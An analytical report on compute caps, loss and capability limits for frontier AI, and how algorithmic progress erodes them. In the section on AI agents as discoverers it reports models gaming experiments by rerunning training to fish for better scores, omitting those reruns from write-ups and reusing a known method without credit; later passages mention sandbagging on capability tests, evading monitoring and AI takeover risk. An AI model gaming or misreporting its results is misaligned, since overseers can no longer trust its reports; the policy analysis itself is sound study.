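The economists multiply three quantities to estimate whether progress sustains its own acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so each 1% of extra research effort yields about 1% of extra efficiency. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Using companies'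 reports, the economists estimate that the increase has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, although it has been rising.

That gap disappears if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as one estimate in the paper has it, while research inputs still grow threefold. The threshold then falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be above it. If AI labour has made research inputs grow faster too, the threshold would be higher than 7%.

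Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, reaches a similarly uncertain answer in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper divides AI research into many tasks. In the model, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires AI to take over new tasks quickly enough and to need less and less compute for the tasks it already does. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83, so the tasks are complements. Tadepalli took the central value from an economic model by Epoch AI, not from data on AI companies.

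Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that draw the inputs from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is usually the obstacle, because doubling all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than the doubling needed for progress to keep accelerating. How fast efficiency rises is also the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing it would remove 45% of that uncertainty.

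An explosion is possible in this model despite the low elasticity because AI can gradually take over the human tasks that hold research back. The only comparable solution to a shortage of compute for experiments is finding ways to learn as much from smaller experiments. Tadepalli deliberately leaves that shortage out and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so we can infer little from the 49% about a cap that restricts experiments.

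Recent progress at Anthropic is some evidence against the most extreme bottleneck view, that σ is exactly zero. If that were true and compute were the scarce input, more AI labour could not have sped up research at all, but METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration there. However, the company's research compute may also have started growing faster, and a σ of 0.5, for example, would still allow some acceleration before compute ran short.

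### AI agents as discoverers

The models above treat AI labour as additional ordinary researchers. Whether AI can make up for scarce compute also depends on whether it can find new methods.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing post-training method and asked each to invent a better one. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments.

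GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when the two were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous assessment gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Sol also seems to have copied techniques it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, so a lucky run could be mistaken for an improvement. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up omitted its own. This is a particular problem under a cap, because the reruns use up scarce compute and people have to check every result.

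Two newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, so the test no longer measured whether they could invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble implementing the idea as well as thinking of one.

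The test used about as much compute as a strict cap would still allow. Sixteen H100s could supply 3,000 GPU-hours in eight days. At half utilization, that is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. On this task, AI labour did not produce a useful discovery with a modest amount of compute. But this was a single task, the models have improved since, and Owen and Bye did not test whether a larger budget would have helped.

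AI does much better when a program can score each attempt. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This work resembles the innovations on Barnett's list that took negligible compute.

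Prime Intellect, an AI company, is running a public experiment that is closer to algorithmic discovery. Its agents look for ways to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss in fewer steps. They start from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest record claim on the public leaderboard is 2,600, or 21% fewer. Most of the successful changes are to the optimizer, and a team with very few chips could look for them.

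It is unclear whether such discoveries carry over to leading models. METR (2026) cautions that agents may solve textbook problems well but be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier. Many of the benchmarks also lack a good human baseline.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of model training much more than others, producing spurts of progress that fade. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute of a training run, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The whole run becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on the same process can't make the run more than twice as efficient. To pass that limit, AI would have to improve the other process too, and if that means changing the model's architecture, each idea may take a lot of compute to test.

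### Tests that could separate the two views

A company could settle much of the dispute by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but note that it would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

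Doubling may be too small a change for that question to work. In the formula above, twice the labour raises output by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and few managers could judge such a difference. Ten times the labour gives 4.6 times the output at the higher σ and 1.8 times at the lower. A regulator would learn more by asking how much a team would still achieve with a tenth of its compute.

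Tests like Epoch AI's could provide similar evidence if the same agents worked with budgets of 300, 3,000 and 30,000 GPU-hours. If their discoveries improved greatly with the budget, compute would be a constraint on discovery. If they improved much more from one model generation to the next at the same budget, a cap on research compute would become much less effective over time. OpenRSI, a project with academic and industry partners, plans agent tests on this scale. One pretraining test would use 18,432 H100-hours per run, with models from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. It could also show whether agents can use small models to predict what will work in larger ones.

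Barnett's study needs an update that covers innovations from 2025 and 2026, including those in post-training, and the compute spent on ideas that failed. Only the companies have those records, most of which would be in the job logs that Dean and Larsen want auditors to check.

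## Capability gains that a training cap does not count

A cap on new training runs leaves the strongest existing models in use. If governments adopted MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP today, people could keep running models trained with a hundred times that much compute. The formula for how long a cap lasts gives the time until a developer could train an equally capable model under the cap, but developers don't need to do that while the original still exists. They would start from the old models and try to get more capability from them.

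Companies could train existing models further, give them more computing power for each task, use their outputs to train other models, or build better software around them. Some could do this without the original developer's help. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model that the US software company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had published.

### Training existing models further

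*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a large run of reinforcement learning. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, totaling about 3 billion tokens of text. A program or another model then scored the attempts.

A $2.6 million run raised the larger of Xiaomi's two models from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks. A $0.9 million run raised the smaller model from 48.7 to 65.7, well above the larger model's starting score. Judging by their size and the amount of training text, the base models took roughly 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so MIRI's cap would prohibit training them from scratch.

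Improving them afterwards might be legal. MIRI's draft limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. The larger model uses 42 billion parameters for each token. It takes about six operations per parameter to learn from a token and two to generate one. Xiaomi's timeline shows 30 steps, so at 3.2 billion tokens per step the total is:

8 × (42 × 10^9) × (96 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP

This rough estimate leaves out grading, discarded attempts and the extra work of handling long texts, and it could be far too low. At $2 per GPU-hour, the $2.6 million price would rent enough H100s to do about 70 times the estimated number of operations at half utilization. Chips are inefficient at generating text, which explains some of the gap but perhaps not all of it. If the estimate is about right, the run would fit under MIRI's limit, though American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve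 it.

The share of compute that developers spend on this stage varies widely. The figures below come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*:

| Project | Compute after pretraining |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning: 3.75% of pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training: more than 10% of pretraining |
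| Full pipeline measured in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* | Reinforcement learning: 17% of total compute, excluding some data generation |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training: more than pretraining |

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much, or 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and the later budget was 10%, or 3 × 10^23. MIRI's limit would therefore have allowed roughly all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning but only a third of the later budget. These conversions assume that chips do as many operations per hour in both stages, which probably overstates the compute used in the later stage.

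The gains have been large. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that matching early reasoning models' scores on three science and mathematics tests without reasoning would have taken ten times as much pretraining compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, that is about two years of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but they may not have caused it. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

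Developers may not keep getting the same gains as they add more reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that different methods reach different performance ceilings, and that some methods that look better in small runs do worse in large ones. A rule that kept developers to today's methods could therefore limit what they gain from old models, even if it allowed a lot of compute. Developers could still write new tasks under such a rule. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same base model as its predecessor but trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

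### More computation at the time of use

A model can often do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer, making several attempts or taking more steps as an agent. This does not change its parameters, so it adds nothing to its training compute.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how a model's scores changed with the number of tokens it could use. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software engineering tasks by about 25%. A budget of up to 5 million tokens improved scores on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%.

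AISI also tested seven models on simulated cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. But newer models made a much bigger difference than larger token budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the network attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8.

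This comparison suggests that a cap could still prevent most of the progress that comes from new generations of models, at least in this field. The effect of a cap also depends on which models exist when it starts. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that extra computation when a model is used could make one below a training threshold as capable as one above it. Ord thought plateaus were the main obstacle to this, since a model like GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much compute. That obstacle has weakened with newer models, which AISI found kept improving with larger budgets, whereas older ones gained less.

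Ord has also compared using extra compute for reinforcement learning with using it when the model is run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines the argument. In OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, 100 times as much compute at the time of use raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On that basis, a developer would need roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match a hundredfold increase in compute at the time of use. Epoch AI considers the estimate weak because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, there were few data points, and training methods have improved since. The two uses of compute also work together, because much of the benefit of reinforcement learning is that it lets a model reason productively for longer.

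People have to pay for this extra computation every time, which limits how widely they can use it. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

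Some of this saving comes from training better models, which a cap would slow, and some from cheaper hardware or more efficient ways of running models. If the full 5- to 10-fold yearly saving came from needing fewer operations, a task that needs 160 H100s today would fit on 16 in 12 to 17 months, and 16 H100s is the largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

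In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers or written reasoning of a stronger one. The student gets a worked solution for each problem, so it can learn without the long search its teacher may have needed. Within a single project, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six fields with large amounts of reinforcement learning, then used their answers to train one general model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, models trained on those answers were only marginally worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

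Distillation can also put some of a large model's abilities into a much smaller one. Xiaomi released a 9-billion-parameter model that had learned from MiMo-V2.6. Training a model of that size on 100 billion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. That total excludes the compute used to train the larger model and to generate its answers.

Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, do unusually well on benchmarks and may eventually be too small for general work as agents. A student model also tends to approach its teacher's level instead of passing it, so distillation on its own is better at spreading the abilities of old models than at extending them. Under a cap on research compute, a distilled model that needs less compute could still speed up self-improvement, because the developer could run more AI researchers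 on the same chips.

### Better software around a model

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a tool-using program with lasting memory can turn a modestly capable model into a powerful agent.

The size of this effect is hard to measure separately, because better software often also lets a model use more tokens, and developers train models to work with particular tools. Xiaomi tested one model in three agent programs that it had not used in training. The average success rate rose from about 50% to 66% as training continued, so the benefits of training seem to carry over to other software. The test does not show how much improving the software would have helped without the training.

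### What each kind of limit counts

The proposals treat these gains very differently:

| Source of the gain | MIRI's draft | Aguirre's cap | Cap on research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an existing model further | Limits a run on an older model to 10^23 FLOP | Adds it to the model's total | Counts it |
| More computation at the time of use | Sets no limit, but inspectors could restrict chip speed | Limits speed, not the total | Counts AI research, not customers' ordinary use |
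| Training on a stronger model's outputs | Counts the student's training | Counts the teacher's training too | Counts it |
| Better software around a model | Does not count it | Does not count it | Counts compute used to develop it |

MIRI's limit on further training applies to a single run, so governments would have to decide whether several rounds on the same model count together toward the limit. Aguirre's speed limit is so high that it would hardly restrict the use of today's models. A cap on research compute covers the most capability gains, but it depends on auditors being able to tell research from other work.

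Ansari finds that neither the EU's training threshold nor the one in the former US executive order creates any duty based on the compute a model uses when it runs.

### When a model can do AI research

A training cap is easiest to enforce if governments can let people use existing models freely. In *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett assumes they can. The regime in the paper follows MIRI's draft, including its restrictions on research. It allows people to run existing models because Barnett does not consider them "catastrophically dangerous".

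That term covers models that could cause a disaster themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model that is good enough at AI research is therefore dangerous by definition, even if it is harmless in every other use. Once such a model exists, limiting training is no longer enough, because people could use it to find algorithms that make the cap obsolete.

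METR's findings at Anthropic weaken Barnett's case for exempting existing models, just as they weaken MIRI's. Barnett does not define how much help counts as substantial. If doubling the pace of progress is enough, the best existing models may already require monitoring under Barnett's definition, and a cap would have to start with the more intrusive regime that Barnett hopes to avoid.

Barnett describes two ways to monitor use. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. The first approach lets people keep using a dangerous model for harmless tasks, but inspectors have to recognise research. A request to make a program run faster looks similar whether the program trains an AI model or prints payslips. The second is simpler to judge, but people lose all the benefits of the dangerous model.

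Either approach would also have to cover small clusters. The weights of the best open models take up about 1 terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, so a cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored could hold one of these models. But it could not run anywhere near the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform. Monitoring large sites would still limit a big automated research programme, though a small group could continue its research undetected, much more slowly.

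Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from use. In Xiaomi's larger run, updating the model accounted for 43.5% of the cost. Generating the model's attempts accounted for 43.8% and grading them for 12.7%, and both steps consist of running models. Inspectors who rely on slow connections between chips to prevent training would therefore directly hinder less than half of this work. They would also need to know where the generated text went.

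### How ready the monitoring is

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying it or enforcing rules about it, and concluded that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production. That rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that it would work as part of a treaty. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, giving five the same rating as Ansari and the other two a more cautious one.

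The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. This is a serious problem for an agreement between the United States and China, because each would need assurance about the other's government as well as its companies. Some controls are built into the model, and anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training.

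Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who run models and keep records, as they might for large training runs. But a training run is one long job for an identifiable customer, while running a model may involve millions of short requests, many of them written by other programs. Reading those requests also invades people's privacy much more than checking a training run.

### How governments could lose the option of a cap

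Barnett lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. One is continued progress in algorithms, and another is new ways of building or using AI, including using much more computation when a model runs. The other three are the development of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can keep itself running without people. Others on the list, such as companies' political influence or a refusal to allow inspections, would be easier to undo.

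Four current trends could remove the option if they continue: the spread of AI chips, better ways of training one model across many small sites, the race to automate AI research, and the growing capability of models in general.

Barnett gives no date by which governments must act, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or which model will first be able to drive AI research by itself. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, a dangerous capability that now needs 100 times the compute a cap allows would come within the cap in about 13 months.

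The paper also says that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. That is plausible if a dangerous model needs only two or three times as much compute as the cap allows. If it needs a hundred times as much, the claim is too pessimistic even at the fastest rate, unless a new approach to AI causes a sudden jump. The size of this gap may matter more than anything else in the argument, and nobody can measure it yet.

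Barnett's case for acting early also depends on the assumption that governments would want to be confident that no rival is secretly training a dangerous model. A government that accepted more risk could manage with less monitoring and might still be able to slow AI later, even after some chips or models had escaped control.

For now, Barnett recommends fairly cheap steps: tracking chips and building location checks into new ones, keeping chip production concentrated, developing better monitoring, following what new models can do, and talking to China. These steps would make a later cap quicker to enforce, but they would do little to slow the search for better algorithms or stop a company from training a model that can automate AI research. Barnett considers both among the hardest changes to reverse.

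## Adjusting the limits as algorithms improve

Most proposals for a compute cap include a way to change it, since better algorithms are expected to make it less effective. Regulators could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or they could limit what a model can do instead of the compute that went into it. Either way, they would also have to plan for when the limit ends.

### A cap that falls every year

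To keep a given capability out of reach, a regulator has to lower the cap by the same yearly factor, g, by which better methods reduce the compute needed. If the cap starts at K FLOP, after t years it must be:

cap = K / g^t

For a cap that starts at MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, this gives:

| Years after the start | g = 1.9 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 |
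| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 10^20 |

The lowest rate comes from very small training runs, and the highest is plausible for a leading company in 2026. A regulator who assumes a rate of 3 when the true rate is 10 will have a cap 11 times too high after two years. The opposite mistake makes the cap 11 times too low and blocks models that may be harmless.

Miotti's treaty would review the cap at least once a year, and in a year the compute needed falls threefold at g = 3 and tenfold at g = 10. With quarterly reviews, which SB 27 would require for its own limits, it would fall 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold between reviews. A regulator could also base each new cap on the compute expected to be needed at the end of the coming period, which is safer but stricter than necessary for most of that time.

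Scheduled reviews are too slow for a sudden advance. The 30-day emergency power in MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body respond at once. In 30 days, ordinary progress lowers the compute needed by about 9% at g = 3 and 17% at g = 10, so the power matters mainly for sudden advances. Suppose researchers publish a method that cuts the compute needed sevenfold, roughly as much as the transformer did. The head could lower the cap from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP the same day. The member countries would then have a month to agree on a lasting change. Without an agreement, the old cap would return even though the method was public.

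As the cap falls, smaller computers can also reach it. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI would leave unmonitored, needs two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Two years into the agreement, at g = 3, it could reach the lowered cap in under three months. To keep that time at two years, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. A home computer with a tenth of an H100's speed could reach the cap in two years of running once the cap had been falling for 4.6 years, or for 2.2 years at g = 10.

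Hardware is also getting cheaper. PauseAI's *mitigating pause failures*, a page by a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, quotes the researcher Nora Belrose as saying that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If hardware keeps getting cheaper at that rate and g is 3, hardware that could train an equally capable model in the same two years would cost about $2,000 after four years. If g is 1.9, the slower rate, the cost would take six years to fall that far.

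Once the cap is low enough for ordinary computers to exceed it, governments could enforce it only by controlling those computers, which would be extremely intrusive and probably impossible. Lowering the cap therefore only postpones the problem, unless methods stop improving for such small training runs. MIRI's restrictions on research would postpone it further by slowing algorithmic progress.

### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

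Developers could set a limit on results without forecasting algorithmic progress. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record in November 2026, he proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

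Pachocki expects models near the next range of losses to have abilities that nobody can name yet and that existing tests may not cover. He also expects them to be better at noticing when people are testing them. He therefore wants companies to agree, before anyone uses such a model, on how to evaluate it and how to challenge the argument that it is safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sees this as a way to carry out the White House accord in which AI companies agreed to set safety standards.

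A loss limit corrects the main fault of a compute cap because it is, in effect, a limit on effective compute. If a developer's methods become three times as efficient, the developer reaches the limit with a third of the FLOP, and nobody has to estimate g or negotiate a lower cap. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one. Pachocki adds that the measure works no matter how much of the development AI has done.

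The limit is also practical to apply during training, because the developer can test saved copies of the model as its loss falls and stop the run when the model reaches the limit.

Comparing companies by loss per token takes more care. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 190. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.475. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop only the second model, although neither is better. Dividing the total loss by characters instead gives 0.19 for both. Defenders of the proposal replied that the correction is easy and that Pachocki had not yet proposed an exact rule.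 Davidmanheim objects that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a rule is unfair to them.

### Kaplan's objections and Anthropic's proposal

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three drawbacks he sees to using loss as a limit.

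The limit doesn't count what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that frontier AI laws relied too much on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs. Replacing FLOP with loss improves the measurement of pretraining but still covers only pretraining.

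Kaplan also thinks a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Finally, he worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit that moved research toward reinforcement learning could therefore make models more dangerous at the same level of capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods.

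Anthropic proposes keeping loss as one of several measures. Developers would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan suggests combining these measures with Amodei's waiting period, which applies only to significantly more capable models. A broad set of measures would make deciding which models qualify less arbitrary. But two of Anthropic's measures are much harder to quantify than loss, and the accounts of the proposal give no thresholds at which a company would have to stop.

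### The AI Futures Project's critique

Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies go at least a few months without training a model with a lower loss. They think it would do some good but less than other ways of slowing down.

They illustrate the problem of gaming with a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because it gives the correct letter a probability of zero. An auditor would notice this trick, but there are subtler ones. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or include data that makes its ordinary predictions worse. Either could be a legitimate design choice, so auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

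Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives unless a company deliberately spoils its model's predictions on the test text. Even then, a company that uses loss to forecast its models' strength would need an accurate figure for its own research, and auditors could look for that figure in internal records. Without access to those records, the rule would depend on the company's good faith.

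Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties: comparing companies, connecting loss to specific dangers, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown floor below which loss cannot fall. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could compare companies using a shared set of test texts. Not knowing the floor or how loss relates to specific dangers makes it hard to choose the right moment to stop, but this does not worry them much because they want AI to slow down now. They take progress outside pretraining more seriously, since post-training alone might produce superhuman AI researchers.

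They also object that the proposal lets companies collect better training methods during the slowdown, and would prefer that it also restrict pretraining research. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, goes further and considers any limit on finished models a poor way to slow AI, because the methods accumulate and China could steal them. Stein-Perlman would rather limit the compute spent on research, and doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume. That doubt applies to every limit that depends on a safety milestone. If the milestone is too vague, companies will argue that they have met it, and if nobody can meet it, the temporary limit becomes permanent.

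### Limits on capability and risk

A capability limit would account for gains from reinforcement learning. A regulator could forbid companies to develop models that score above a certain level on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It could instead let companies develop such models but not use them for AI research, an option that Lifland and colleagues mention. Or it could use the scores only to check whether a compute cap was working, and tighten the cap if models improved faster than planned.

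A limit of 140 points on Anthropic's version of the index would have allowed GPT-4.5 and blocked o1 and o3, while a loss limit of 0.89 would have done the reverse.

To enforce a capability limit, auditors need access to companies' internal models and a supply of tests that developers haven't seen. Companies might train models to deliberately do badly on tests of AI research ability. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of it. Good tests are already becoming scarce. Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

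The measurement also comes late. A developer can calculate the FLOP for a run before it starts, but can't get a final score until the model is trained, when somebody could already steal the weights. A model that passes may later exceed the limit if a user gives it better tools or more time to reason, so auditors would have to test it again.

A limit on assessed risk also depends on whether a company can handle the models it has. In the version Lifland and colleagues propose, independent assessors have the same access as employees, and the government takes a weighted average of the assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company.

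Their example shows how to choose a number. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The assessors think this system could reduce the chance to about 40% without losing the American lead over China. For three companies, Lifland and colleagues convert this into an average limit of roughly 1% per company per month. Over 18 months, the total risk is:

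1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

But if a slower transition takes 30 months, the same monthly limit allows a total risk of about 60%, so a regulator would have to lower the limit as the schedule lengthened. Even 1% a month is very high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

A risk limit has the advantage of rewarding every kind of caution. Unlike a compute cap, it would give a company credit for the lower risk of a design that needs ten times the compute but is easier to monitor, and it would give the company a reason to withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, instead of merely slowing down.

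But the assessors need enough expertise to predict how a company will behave during rapid change, including what it will do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected. A monthly estimate also gives companies little reason to invest in safety research whose benefits come years later. It may leave out the risk that another country will steal the model, since that risk arises partly outside the company. A risk limit would also take longer to prepare than a compute cap.

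### What happens when a limit ends

An overhang is potential progress that builds up while a limit is in force and that developers can use quickly once the limit ends. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates the original worry about overhangs with a hypothetical five-year ban on AI progress. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can suddenly train models with much more compute than before.

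Almost every limit creates some overhang, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge. A loss limit lets unused algorithms accumulate. A cap on research compute leaves companies with chips they could move back to research, and a waiting period leaves them with models they have not yet used.

In a simple example, a developer that trains models with 10^26 FLOP must stay under 10^24 FLOP for three years, after which the cap is lifted all at once. The table gives the effective compute of the developer's largest possible run, counted from the day the cap began. In cases where methods improve, they improve threefold a year, and in cases where the developer keeps buying chips, its compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

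| What continues under the cap | Just before the cap ends | Just after | Compared with the 10^26 FLOP models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^24 | 10^26 | No gain |
| Better methods | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 27-fold |
| More chips | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 16-fold |
| Both | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^28 | 420-fold |

In the last row, the developer ends up where it would have been without the cap, but makes three years of progress in the time one training run takes. In the first row, there is no dangerous jump, because people were using models of that size throughout. The size of the overhang therefore depends mostly on what the agreement lets people do while the cap is in place. MIRI's draft restricts research on both algorithms and chips, and PauseAI also wants to pause relevant hardware improvements.

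Estimates of the hardware part vary widely. A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculated that a billion dollars might buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards in that time, each four times as fast as the last. At Belrose's rate, three years would give only a 2.3-fold improvement. The slower rate comes from a 15-year record and looks more credible, so new purchases and better algorithms probably matter more than cheaper chips.

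After a pause, developers may not be able to immediately use all the advances that built up during it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, the developer catches up with the capabilities it would have had without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two, and asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, capability depends mostly on compute, and a developer could go straight to a huge training run. If it would have been much weaker, developers learn a lot from each intermediate generation and would have to go through those steps after the pause.

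Scale-dependent innovations make this harder to predict. Under a low cap, researchers could not check which new methods work in a large run. After the cap ended, they might need months of tests, or they might find that an ordinary-looking method worked far better than expected.

Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. This makes a sudden jump less likely, although few technologies depend on something that improves as quickly as computing. OpenAI's recent history may be a closer comparison. If gw is right that the steep fall in loss analysed by Cotra and Denain came from two years of accumulated research, then a backlog of methods can produce rapid catch-up even without a legal pause.

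A regulator could prevent most of the jump in AI capabilities that would follow the end of a cap by raising the cap in small steps, testing the new models at each step and stopping if something went wrong. This works only if the regulator stays in control. If a country breaks an agreement or a government suddenly repeals its law, developers can immediately use all their chips and methods, and rivals have a reason to do the same. Stolen algorithms could cause a jump even while the limit is in force.

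### Whether the time gained is worth it

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm because of the overhang from the claim that a pause helps less than a simple estimate suggests. People often confuse these claims. Much of the evidence above supports only the second, weaker claim, which is no reason to reject a cap.

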